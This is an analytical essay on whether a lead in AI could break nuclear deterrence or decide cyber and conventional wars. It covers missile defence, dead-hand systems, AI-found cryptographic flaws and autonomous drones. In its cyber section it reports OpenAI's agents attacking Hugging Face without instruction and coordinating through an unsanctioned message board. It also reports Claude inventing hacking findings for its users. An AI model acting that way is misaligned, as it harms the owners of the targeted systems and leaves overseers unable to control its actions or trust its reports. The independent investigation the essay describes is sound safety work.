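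Some of the best recent evidence concerns Golden Dome, President Trump's planned national missile shield. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, put the price of a similar system at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* explains that the largest cost would be 7,800 satellites carrying interceptors. They would have to orbit low enough to reach a missile within three to five minutes. At that height, drag from the thin air would limit each satellite to about five years, so nearly 1,600 would have to be replaced each year.

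Even this system would not disarm Russia or China. The CBO concluded that a peer's full-scale attack could overwhelm it, and warned that "'fully engage' is not the same as 'fully defeat'" (DefenseScoop, 2026). On cost, the general in charge of Golden Dome replied that outside groups "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out", according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Cheaper satellites would answer the cost objection, but a rival could also build more missiles.

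*Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American Physical Society, examined defence against North Korea, a far weaker opponent. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, the report found that the current American system for hitting warheads in space will not reliably stop more than the simplest attacks within 15 years. Israel's success against short-range rockets is a poor guide because those are much simpler targets.

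AI might help to distinguish warheads from decoys, assign interceptors and design cheaper satellites, but it cannot change how far an interceptor must travel in three minutes. If Aschenbrenner's robot factories existed, a country could perhaps afford tens of thousands of satellites. For missile defence, production volume may therefore matter more than better software.

The other side also has many ways to respond. It can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, can cross an ocean under any missile shield. Fearon thinks Russia developed it partly because of concern about American missile defence.

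An imperfect missile defense would be most useful to a country that had already struck first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the CBO's hypothetical system could engage a small-scale attack from Russia or China. An attacker that destroyed most of an arsenal might hope to intercept the few missiles left. This is more plausible than destroying every weapon or intercepting every missile, but the attacker would have to rely on two untested systems on the same day. Neither system would stop a nuclear torpedo or a smuggled bomb.

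### Fearon's case and a reply

Fearon uses "AGI" broadly, for everything from current models to superintelligence, and argues that none of it is likely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons. He objects to debates in which one person describes a defence and another just imagines an AI that defeats it. If AI can do anything that physics allows, he argues, the only sensible policy is to destroy all AI work immediately. He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence could not do, such as travel faster than light or predict a general's private coin toss. A defender who moves weapons at random would deny it some of the information it needs for a disarming strike.

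His conclusion applies to countries with "well-postured" nuclear forces, meaning forces arranged to survive an attack. He accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed if the target changed nothing, but he expects the target to respond. How well it can respond depends on how much warning it has. A defender with ten years' warning can build quieter submarines and bury more cables, while one with six months may have to rely on what it already has. Much of the chapter also rests on his own judgement, which he acknowledges with phrases such as "my guess".

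In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply to Fearon that a superintelligence might be so far beyond human understanding that people speculating about whether it could defeat a nuclear deterrent would be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They do not try to show that his countermeasures would fail, and they think it matters more whether humans would still control such a system at all.

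The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to treat Fearon's list of countermeasures as complete. It is a weaker reason to expect disarmament, because it would equally support any other ability one might imagine AI having. Gorillas also have nothing like a nuclear arsenal, which is dangerous as long as a few simple weapons still work, even without a brilliant plan for using them. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more specific case. Military planners have long considered strikes on an enemy's nuclear forces, and Pimpale argues that a large lead in AI could make such a strike feasible, so that a war between great powers might begin and end within hours.

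On the evidence available in 2026, Fearon is right about existing systems and modest improvements on them. A lead of a few months would not enable China to disarm the United States. But no one can confidently rule out that a country could disarm a nuclear rival if it alone had superintelligence for years.

### If deterrence holds, and if it fails

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib make an argument that does not depend on whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. They argue that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, because other nuclear powers can still destroy it. If AGI breaks deterrence, they argue, the result is extremely dangerous whoever wins, because countries will take desperate measures to keep their weapons usable.

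The first half challenges premise 1 of the argument for racing, but a state could still lose a lot. Nuclear threats are credible only over stakes that seem worth the risk. As Goldstein and Salib note, American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine's fate did not threaten the existence of the United States. Washington also could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A country with far better AI could expect to win wars of this kind and might start more of them. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a US that lost the race would lose "the power to police the globe" but could still defend its own territory.

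For American allies and for Taiwan, that is a serious loss. It might be less complete than Goldstein and Salib imply, because in Fearon's auction a country losing a conventional war can still raise the risk of a nuclear one. How much risk it would accept depends on how much it cares about the outcome. China may care more about Taiwan than the US does, in which case American nuclear weapons would compensate poorly for weaker conventional forces.

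The second half of the argument is less troubling for someone who wants to race, because they can agree that the end of deterrence would be dangerous for everyone and still prefer that their own country be the one with working weapons. But Goldstein and Salib show that winning would not make that country safe, because its rivals would see the danger coming and act while they still could.

### The fear of being disarmed

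Those rivals might act even if AI could never disarm them, because governments respond to what they believe. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on leaders' beliefs and expectations about AI, whatever the technology can do. Rendall and colleagues likewise argue, against Fearon, that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon partly agrees. He doubts that a leader would coolly plan a disarming attack and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

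A frightened government can disperse its nuclear weapons by sending submarines to sea and moving missile trucks out of their garages. This makes the weapons harder to destroy, but a country preparing to attack would do the same. The other side may raise its own readiness in response, a pattern known as a security dilemma.

It can also let more people order a launch, so that killing the president or cutting communications does not prevent retaliation. Goldstein and Salib expect the US to consider this if AI-guided drones could assassinate its leaders. But an accident, a misunderstanding or a disobedient officer could then start a nuclear war.

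A state can go further and automate retaliation with a "dead hand" system, which launches, or passes on the authority to launch, when it detects that an attack has cut off the leadership. Russia reportedly still has a partly automatic Soviet system called Perimeter. According to the Modern War Institute, North Korea stated in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. The US and China have promised to keep humans in control, but some American analysts want a dead hand too. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the US might need an automated response based on AI because new weapons leave so little time to react.

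Automation may even make threats more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems were more credible because they reduced human control. A government that wants to deter an enemy therefore has a reason to choose an automated system, even though it is harder to stop after a mistake.

Haste makes mistakes more likely. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI made it easier to locate warheads and submarines, nuclear powers would have to take increasingly ambiguous warnings seriously. An officer in Petrov's position might then have less time to question a warning, and with a "dead hand" system, which retaliates automatically,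 no one would question it.

The Modern War Institute suggests that AI could also discourage an attack by filling the contest between hiders and finders with decoys and false data. A would-be attacker may never feel sure that it has found every weapon, and so may hold back. The risk of war also depends on how a worried country protects itself. Quieter submarines and better decoys help its weapons survive without giving anyone less time to decide. Delegating launch authority and automating launch also make retaliation more certain, but they make an accidental war more likely.

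## Could AI be decisive in cyber conflict?

A country that designs a better drone still has to build thousands of them, but it can copy a hacking program in seconds. If a lead of only a few months in AI could ever be decisive, it would most likely be through cyberattacks.

A decisive cyber advantage is the ability to disable a rival's armed forces or essential services at a chosen moment, and for long enough to matter, while one's own systems keep working. Most hacking is done to gather intelligence or make money, and spies want the systems they enter to keep running so that they can keep collecting information. In May 2021 a criminal gang's attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a line that carries almost half of the US East Coast's fuel. Drivers queued for petrol, but the company restarted the line five days later, and the gang gained no power over American policy.

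How long a disruption must last to be decisive depends on what else the attacker is doing. An hour without air-defence radar could be a disaster if enemy bombers are already on their way, but a nuisance otherwise. A month without electricity would kill people, but a government that still had an army and nuclear weapons might fight back instead of giving in. Its nuclear command systems are largely cut off from other networks, so they would be harder to reach than its power stations.

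The attacker's own systems also have to survive. In June 2017 Russian military hackers attacked companies in Ukraine with NotPetya, a program that destroys data. It spread around the world, caused about $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate, and hit Russian firms, including the oil company Rosneft. A country with excellent hacking tools but fragile networks would have good reason to hesitate.

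### What AI has changed since 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its AI model Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group but does not give its evidence. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes on it.

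The hackers mostly used ordinary tools that anyone can obtain, so the AI mainly contributed labour. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check everything.

This was espionage, which can succeed despite a high failure rate because a spy can try 30 organisations and settle for the few that are careless. A commander who needs a specific radar network to fail on a specific night can't switch to an easier target.

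The campaign also complicates the usual picture of an AI race, because the Chinese group used an American model and so did not need China to be ahead in AI, or even level with the US. But Anthropic could watch what the hackers did and ban their accounts, which would have been impossible if they had run a Chinese model on their own computers.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from general release. One flaw it found had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

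A puzzle tests one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

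These networks had nobody defending them, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Even a small chance of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. If alert defenders had a 5 percent chance of noticing each of 32 steps, an attacker would complete them all unnoticed only about 19 percent of the time (0.95^32). AISI concludes that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network, but says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones.

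The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI's estimate of how long these abilities take to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a country three months behind has about 64 percent of the leader's capability, and a country six months behind has about 41 percent. That is a real handicap, but it is far smaller than the gap between a modern army and a medieval one.

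In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when they attacked the platform over several days, although nobody had told them to. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and a colleague from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack.

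The incident is better evidence of offensive ability than any simulation, because the target was real. But it also suggests that a government would struggle to use such agents as a weapon. A decisive attack has to happen when the attacker chooses and hit only the chosen targets, and the attack by OpenAI's agents met neither condition. People who favour restraint see the same incident as a warning about loss of control.

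### Access, repair and the war in Ukraine

To disable a power station when a war starts, hackers usually have to get into its network beforehand, learn how that plant works and stay hidden until the order comes, which can take months or years. In February 2024 American security agencies warned that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, were doing this in the United States. The hackers had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, in some cases at least five years earlier, and the agencies believed they were preparing to cause disruption in a crisis.

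Volt Typhoon is strong evidence for fears of a Chinese cyberattack, but it has little to do with who has the best AI model. AI could greatly reduce the labor needed to prepare such attacks, so a government with enough skilled hackers to prepare attacks on 50 targets might prepare thousands if AI did most of the work. But defenders would also have more hidden footholds to find, and finding a few could expose the rest.

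Using a secret flaw also tends to reveal it. Once an attack begins, engineers study it, software companies fix the flaw and everyone else can install the fix. A stock of secret flaws therefore differs from a stock of missiles, because using one can make many others useless. This gives the attacker a reason to use everything at once, which means relying on a plan that nobody has tried at full scale.

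Ukraine is the best test so far of what a capable state can achieve with cyberattacks. Russian hackers cut power to around 230,000 customers there in December 2015 and caused another outage in Kyiv a year later. Engineers restored the electricity within hours both times. When Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, it had one of the world's most experienced cyber forces, had practised against Ukraine for years and had chosen the date.

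About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat. Ukrainian forces used the network, and a Ukrainian official later described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The attack was well prepared and well timed, but Ukrainian forces kept fighting, found other ways to communicate and soon had Starlink satellite terminals, and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

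Later attacks followed a similar course. In April 2022 Ukraine, with help from foreign companies, stopped an attack on the grid that officials said could have cut power to two million people. That October, Russian hackers caused a power cut during a wave of missile strikes that did far more damage. In December 2023 they knocked out Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million customers. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the company's systems since at least May. Seven months of preparation led to roughly a week of disruption, which the service said had little effect on the army, as it did not depend on commercial networks.

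Ukraine's experience leaves open whether AI could make cyberattacks decisive. Human hackers ran these operations and could prepare only a limited number at a time. If AI made it possible to launch a hundred attacks like the one on Viasat in the same hour, they might overwhelm the engineers who have to repair the damage. Another country might also be less prepared than Ukraine, which had years of warning and help from foreign companies that hosted its data and hunted for intruders.

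Still, several of the things that helped Ukraine withstand cyberattacks would also work against an attacker whose AI finds more software flaws. Engineers could switch parts of the grid by hand, the army had other radios, and allies could send new equipment. The Viasat attack was potentially most valuable in the first hours of the invasion, when confusion could have helped Russian troops reach Kyiv, though they failed for other reasons. A cyberattack by a rival with better AI would probably also matter most as support for conventional forces at the start of a war over somewhere like Taiwan.

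### The offence-defence balance and the patching interval

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending, at a given level of technology. In cyberspace, defenders own the system under attack, so they can inspect its code before anyone else sees it, watch everything that happens inside and switch parts of it off. These advantages count against the common assumption that attackers have the edge because defenders have to close every way in.

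AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws, and which side benefits more may change as AI improves. In their 2019 paper "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?", Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that growing investment often favours attackers at first and defenders later, and they apply this to automated searches for software flaws.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds any given flaw with the same probability, independently of the other, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. If each side finds 1 percent of the flaws, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that the defender has missed. If each side finds half, the attacker will almost certainly have at least one such flaw, and about 25 on average. If each side finds 99.9 percent, the defender misses almost nothing, and the attacker's chance falls to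 about 10 percent.

If the two sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender further. But if the attacker's model finds 99 percent of the flaws and the defender's finds only half, the attacker would have about 50 usable flaws. This is roughly what advocates of racing fear from a Chinese lead, and the fear is reasonable if the lead is large.

Defenders have had a head start so far. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks among the participants, and says that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Anthropic's models also found several serious flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, and Mozilla repaired them. Limiting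 who could use a finished model was a form of restraint, and it improved American security because no rival had an equal model on the same day.

The example's least realistic assumption is that defenders repair a flaw as soon as they find it. In practice there is a patching interval, the time between discovering a flaw and securing the systems that contain it. Someone has to write, test and distribute a repair, called a patch, and then every owner of an affected system has to install it. AI can speed up the writing and much of the testing, but it helps less when a hospital cannot switch off its equipment right away or a small water company has no security staff.

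Publishing a patch can increase the risk to owners who are slow to install it, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. Anthropic reported that Mythos turned one publicly known flaw in the Linux operating system into a working attack in under a day, for less than $2,000. A skilled person would normally need weeks, so owners who used to have weeks to install a patch may now have a day.

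Representative Mast's claim that a lead of six days could matter seems partly right. In six days, a leading country's AI could find many flaws and perhaps write most of the patches, but millions of organisations could not install them in that time. An attacker needs only to find the flaws and use them, so a very short lead helps an attacker more than a defender. It helps most when the attacker is already inside the networks it wants to damage, as Volt Typhoon was.

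How much a lead in AI protects a defender depends on how quickly the defender can patch its systems. If a country is three months ahead, flaws in its browsers, which update themselves, may be fixed within weeks, well before a rival catches up. But if a system takes five years to repair, the rival will have almost five years to attack it after catching up. Doubling the lead to six months would shorten that period by only three months, while halving the repair time would shorten it by two and a half years.

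Some systems are never patched. Factories, water plants and weapons often contain decades-old computers whose makers no longer supply patches or no longer exist. Owners can disconnect these computers from other networks, keep manual controls or replace them. A national lead in AI does little to protect such equipment, because its flaws will still be there whenever a rival's models become good enough to find them.

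### Cryptography as a hard case

Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, and banks, armies and phone networks all rely on a few shared methods. A flaw in the mathematics behind one of these methods would affect every product that uses it, not just the users of a single program, and the only fix would be to switch to a different method. If AI could produce a decisive cyber weapon, a secret way to break common encryption would be a strong candidate.

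AI began to find weaknesses of this kind in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used Mythos to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. A large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so the US standards agency, NIST, has chosen the lattice methods ML-KEM and ML-DSA as replacements. Anthropic's main result is a faster way for a quantum computer to attack some lattice problems.

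*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), explains that the attack does not break NIST's standards. It is faster only in that the number of operations it needs grows more slowly as the problem gets bigger. For example, doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies 2^n by 2^256, but multiplies n^(log₂ n) by only 2^17, or about 131,000. The actual attack starts from so many operations that this slower growth doesn't make it practical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards, and older attacks still require less computation.

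The panel expects the attack to improve. It recommends continuing the switch to the new standards, at the highest security level each use allows, and developing alternatives based on other mathematics. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its results strengthen the case for lattices with less internal structure. NIST (2026) "remains confident" in its standards.

A separate set of discoveries is more worrying, and much less about it is public. On 2 December American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed findings that affect some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told operators of classified systems to speed up their switch at once. According to a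 news report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's new standards. Neither company has named the affected methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) made an informed guess, based on which methods the NSA wants to remove, that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official quoted in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), thinks people are reading too much into the warnings. Cryptographers also call a method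 "broken" when an attack takes less computation than it should, even if the attack is still impractical.

If the worst guesses are right and China had made the discovery first, it could have read a great deal of secret traffic, including old messages it had recorded, and impersonated trusted senders. That would have been one of the greatest intelligence successes in history, and it could have helped China prepare many break-ins. But China would still have had to get into each military system and disable it at the right time. And because two American companies found the weaknesses separately, a country that found them first could not count on keeping them to itself for long.

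The switch will be slow. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. An order President Trump signed in June 2026 gives the government's most important systems until 2030 or 2031, and agencies as a whole until 2035. If work on the most important systems went steadily from December 2026 to the end of 2030, a three-month head start would cover about 6 percent of it.

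The American government has responded partly by slowing AI research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their AI-powered cryptography work at the NSA's request, according to two unnamed people cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story. One of them said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The pause covers only cryptography, and the companies can still train stronger models, so it need not shrink the overall American lead by two months. But it could let Chinese researchers catch up in code-breaking.

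Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign companies can do the same research, and told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". He is probably right about the long run. A short delay could still help if it keeps an attack out of circulation while the most important systems switch, but it also postpones the discovery of other weaknesses that defenders would want to know about.

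## AI in conventional war: weapons, speed and production

A cyberattack might switch off Taiwan's radars for an hour, but China would still need aircraft, missiles and ships to take advantage of it. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which Amodei warns that Chinese AI projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". Bauschard replies, much as Fearon does about drone swarms, that a better model doesn't by itself put drones on a battlefield.

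AI could change the outcome of a conventional war by guiding large numbers of weapons, helping commanders choose targets and plans, or speeding up the design and manufacture of arms. Each use has a different bottleneck.

### Autonomous weapons in large numbers

Most attack drones in Ukraine have had a human pilot, who watches video from the drone's camera and steers by radio. An army can fly only as many of these drones at once as it has trained pilots, and the enemy can break the link by jamming the radio. With AI guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and software on the drone tracks the target and steers the rest of the way, even if the link fails.

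*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Units could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Soldiers could learn to operate such drones in half an hour to a day.

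AI guidance may improve hit rates by less than CSIS's figures suggest. CSIS relied on interviews with officials and manufacturers, not on a controlled trial. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports a Ukrainian official's 2024 estimate that manually flown drones hit 30 to 50 percent of the time. AI guidance would roughly double that rate, whereas the midpoints of CSIS's ranges imply a fivefold increase. The gain presumably depends a lot on how heavy the jamming is and how good the pilots are.

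Either way, AI increases the effect of the weapons that factories deliver. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and began buying only 10,000 with AI guidance. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the Ukrainian military wanted half of its 2025 drone purchases to have AI guidance. If AI-guided drones were three to four times as likely to hit as ordinary ones, a fleet with equal numbers of each would score 2 to 2.5 times as many hits as the same number of ordinary drones.

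Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that AI guidance spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and, in 2026, among winged drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front. One of these, the polystyrene Hornet, carries a 4.5-kilogram payload and costs $6,000, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, according to *ЗСУ масовано запускають мілдстрайк Hornet по росіянах*, a news report by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал. Together they would have cost about $60 million and carried about 45 tonnes, as much as the warheads of roughly 100 Tomahawk cruise missiles. Axe thinks such drones may prove decisive. However, they are suited to attacking trucks, not bridges or large ships.

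None of this requires a frontier model. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, often starting from open-source software, because the drone has to run them on a cheap chip. Russia has access to similar parts. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* traced more than half of the AI-related components recovered from Russian drones to companies based in the United States, and most were ordinary commercial electronics. Frontier models may help engineers write and update guidance software faster, but a country six months behind in frontier AI could still have equally good drones.

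A true swarm, in which drones communicate, divide up targets and adapt together, would nearly eliminate the shortage of pilots. CSIS found only small experiments with swarms in Ukraine. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine learning still relied on an operator and could not adapt to new conditions on their own. The Chinese military has since broadcast a test in which one soldier directed 200 drones (DroneXL, 2026), but the test involved no enemy, so it is weak evidence of how the drones would perform in combat.

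If one person can direct hundreds of drones, numbers will matter more. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends that the American military use AI to exploit mass and deception. According to ScienceBlog, the report applies a mathematical model from the First World War to drones, and 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller number of better ones.

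The best-known model of that period, by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, assumes that each side destroys enemy weapons at a rate proportional to the number of its own weapons still working. A side's fighting strength is then the effectiveness of each weapon multiplied by the square of their number, because a larger force shoots more and gives the enemy more targets. A side outnumbered three to one needs weapons nine times as effective to match the enemy, and AI that quadrupled effectiveness would offset only a two-to-one disadvantage. This square law fails when many of the weapons can't reach the enemy, or when they are one-way drones that never fight each other. Doubling the hit rate of such drones has the same effect as doubling their number.

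The enemy also adapts. Weisiger expects any system that gives one side a clear advantage to become the other side's obvious target, forcing an army to replace its best equipment constantly. The rate of resupply then limits what even excellent AI can do. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) describes how Russia began using more jet-powered drones just as Ukraine was getting closer to managing slower ones.

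### Faster decisions about targets and plans

The United States used AI on a large scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Its Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combined hundreds of intelligence sources and recommended targets, with Anthropic's Claude as an additional reasoning layer. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the regional commander, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Another commander credited AI with getting intelligence to aircrews in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes.

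It is hard to say how many of those strikes AI made possible. Planners usually begin a war with a target list that analysts have compiled over years, and the US bombed Iraq very heavily at the start of the 2003 invasion, before such software existed. After the first day in Iran, the average fell to roughly 320 targets a day, which suggests that the speed of analysis did not set the pace of the strikes.

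Cooper said that the US achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region and had effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, even though Cooper had reportedly told Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

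Fast targeting also uses up missiles. American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks in the Iran war, by a CSIS estimate in Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore*. That is more than 11 years of purchases at the previous decade's average of 86 a year. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* estimated that the US might have used over half of its stock of four important munitions in 39 days, and that rebuilding the stocks of all seven it studied would take one to four years. CSIS thought that enough remained for any plausible course of the war. But in July Trump reportedly called off a major attack because of a shortage of interceptors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026).

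An army that uses AI to find targets ten times as fast can use up its missiles in a tenth of the time. Choosing better targets would be more valuable, but there is little sign so far that AI helps with this. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's AI made American strikes more accurate or reduced harm. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its own findings. Software that combines sources quickly can still pass on outdated information.

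AI might eventually plan whole campaigns better than human staff officers. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, explains how this could produce a sudden advantage. It defines a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions whose consequences a planner can reliably evaluate. Some moves are traps that look attractive but turn out badly several steps later. If the harm appears only after eight steps, a side that can plan nine steps ahead can set the trap, and a side that can plan only seven ahead may fall into it. A small improvement in planning could therefore give a side a large advantage if it lets that side foresee such a trap, but otherwise make little difference.

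A good reply is that no planner can foresee an opponent's random choices, such as the private coin toss in Fearon's example. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on the French and British not working out the German plan in time. Weisiger thinks AGI might find the best gamble but could not remove the risk. But real armies are more predictable than a coin toss. Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official interviewed for the OpenAI paper, fears that AI will help enemies find American forces because "we have patterns in the way we do operations".

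### Designing and building weapons faster

To illustrate what faster research could do, Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, and the science would already be 50 years beyond the level planners would have expected it to reach by the time the submarine retired. This is not a forecast. Pruet and colleagues think the case for faster science is getting stronger, but nobody has a sound way to project how much faster it will be. They also leave open whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster.

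Designing a weapon takes up only part of the time needed to arm a country with it. Suppose a missile takes two years to design, two to test and four to manufacture in quantity. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the total falls from 8 years to 6.2. Even if design took no time, the total would be 6 years. Simulation could shorten the testing, but engineers would still have to fire real rocket motors, and factories would still need tools, explosives and trained workers.

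Production can be slow even when a weapon's design is finished. Lockheed Martin makes about 600 Patriot interceptors a year and aims to reach about 2,000 by the end of the decade, according to Fox News. Better AI research would do little to help it reach that target unless it also improved manufacturing.

### Factories and the spread of technology

China's production advantage is especially large in shipbuilding. A US Navy intelligence estimate that became public in 2023 put the annual capacity of Chinese shipyards at about 23.2 million tons and American shipyards at less than 100,000 tons, a ratio of more than 230 to one. This greatly overstates the military gap, because Chinese yards mostly build cargo ships and tankers, and American yards still produce some of the world's most capable warships and submarines. But a country with that many docks and welders can repair and replace ships far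 more easily in a long war, even if its AI is second best.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book "Technology and the Rise of Great Powers" that states gain more from a general-purpose technology, such as machine tools or computers, by spreading it through the whole economy than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to the many American mechanical engineers who put machinery to use across many industries. Japan likewise excelled in electronics in the 1980s, but the United States gained more from computing.

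In a separate paper on electricity, Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that such technologies transform armed forces too, but that the change takes decades and mainly benefits countries with a broad industrial base. If that holds for AI, a modest delay to frontier models does little harm, provided that companies and armies keep learning to use the models they have. However, Ding's theory is based on a handful of cases, and it concerns long-run power more than the outcome of a particular war.

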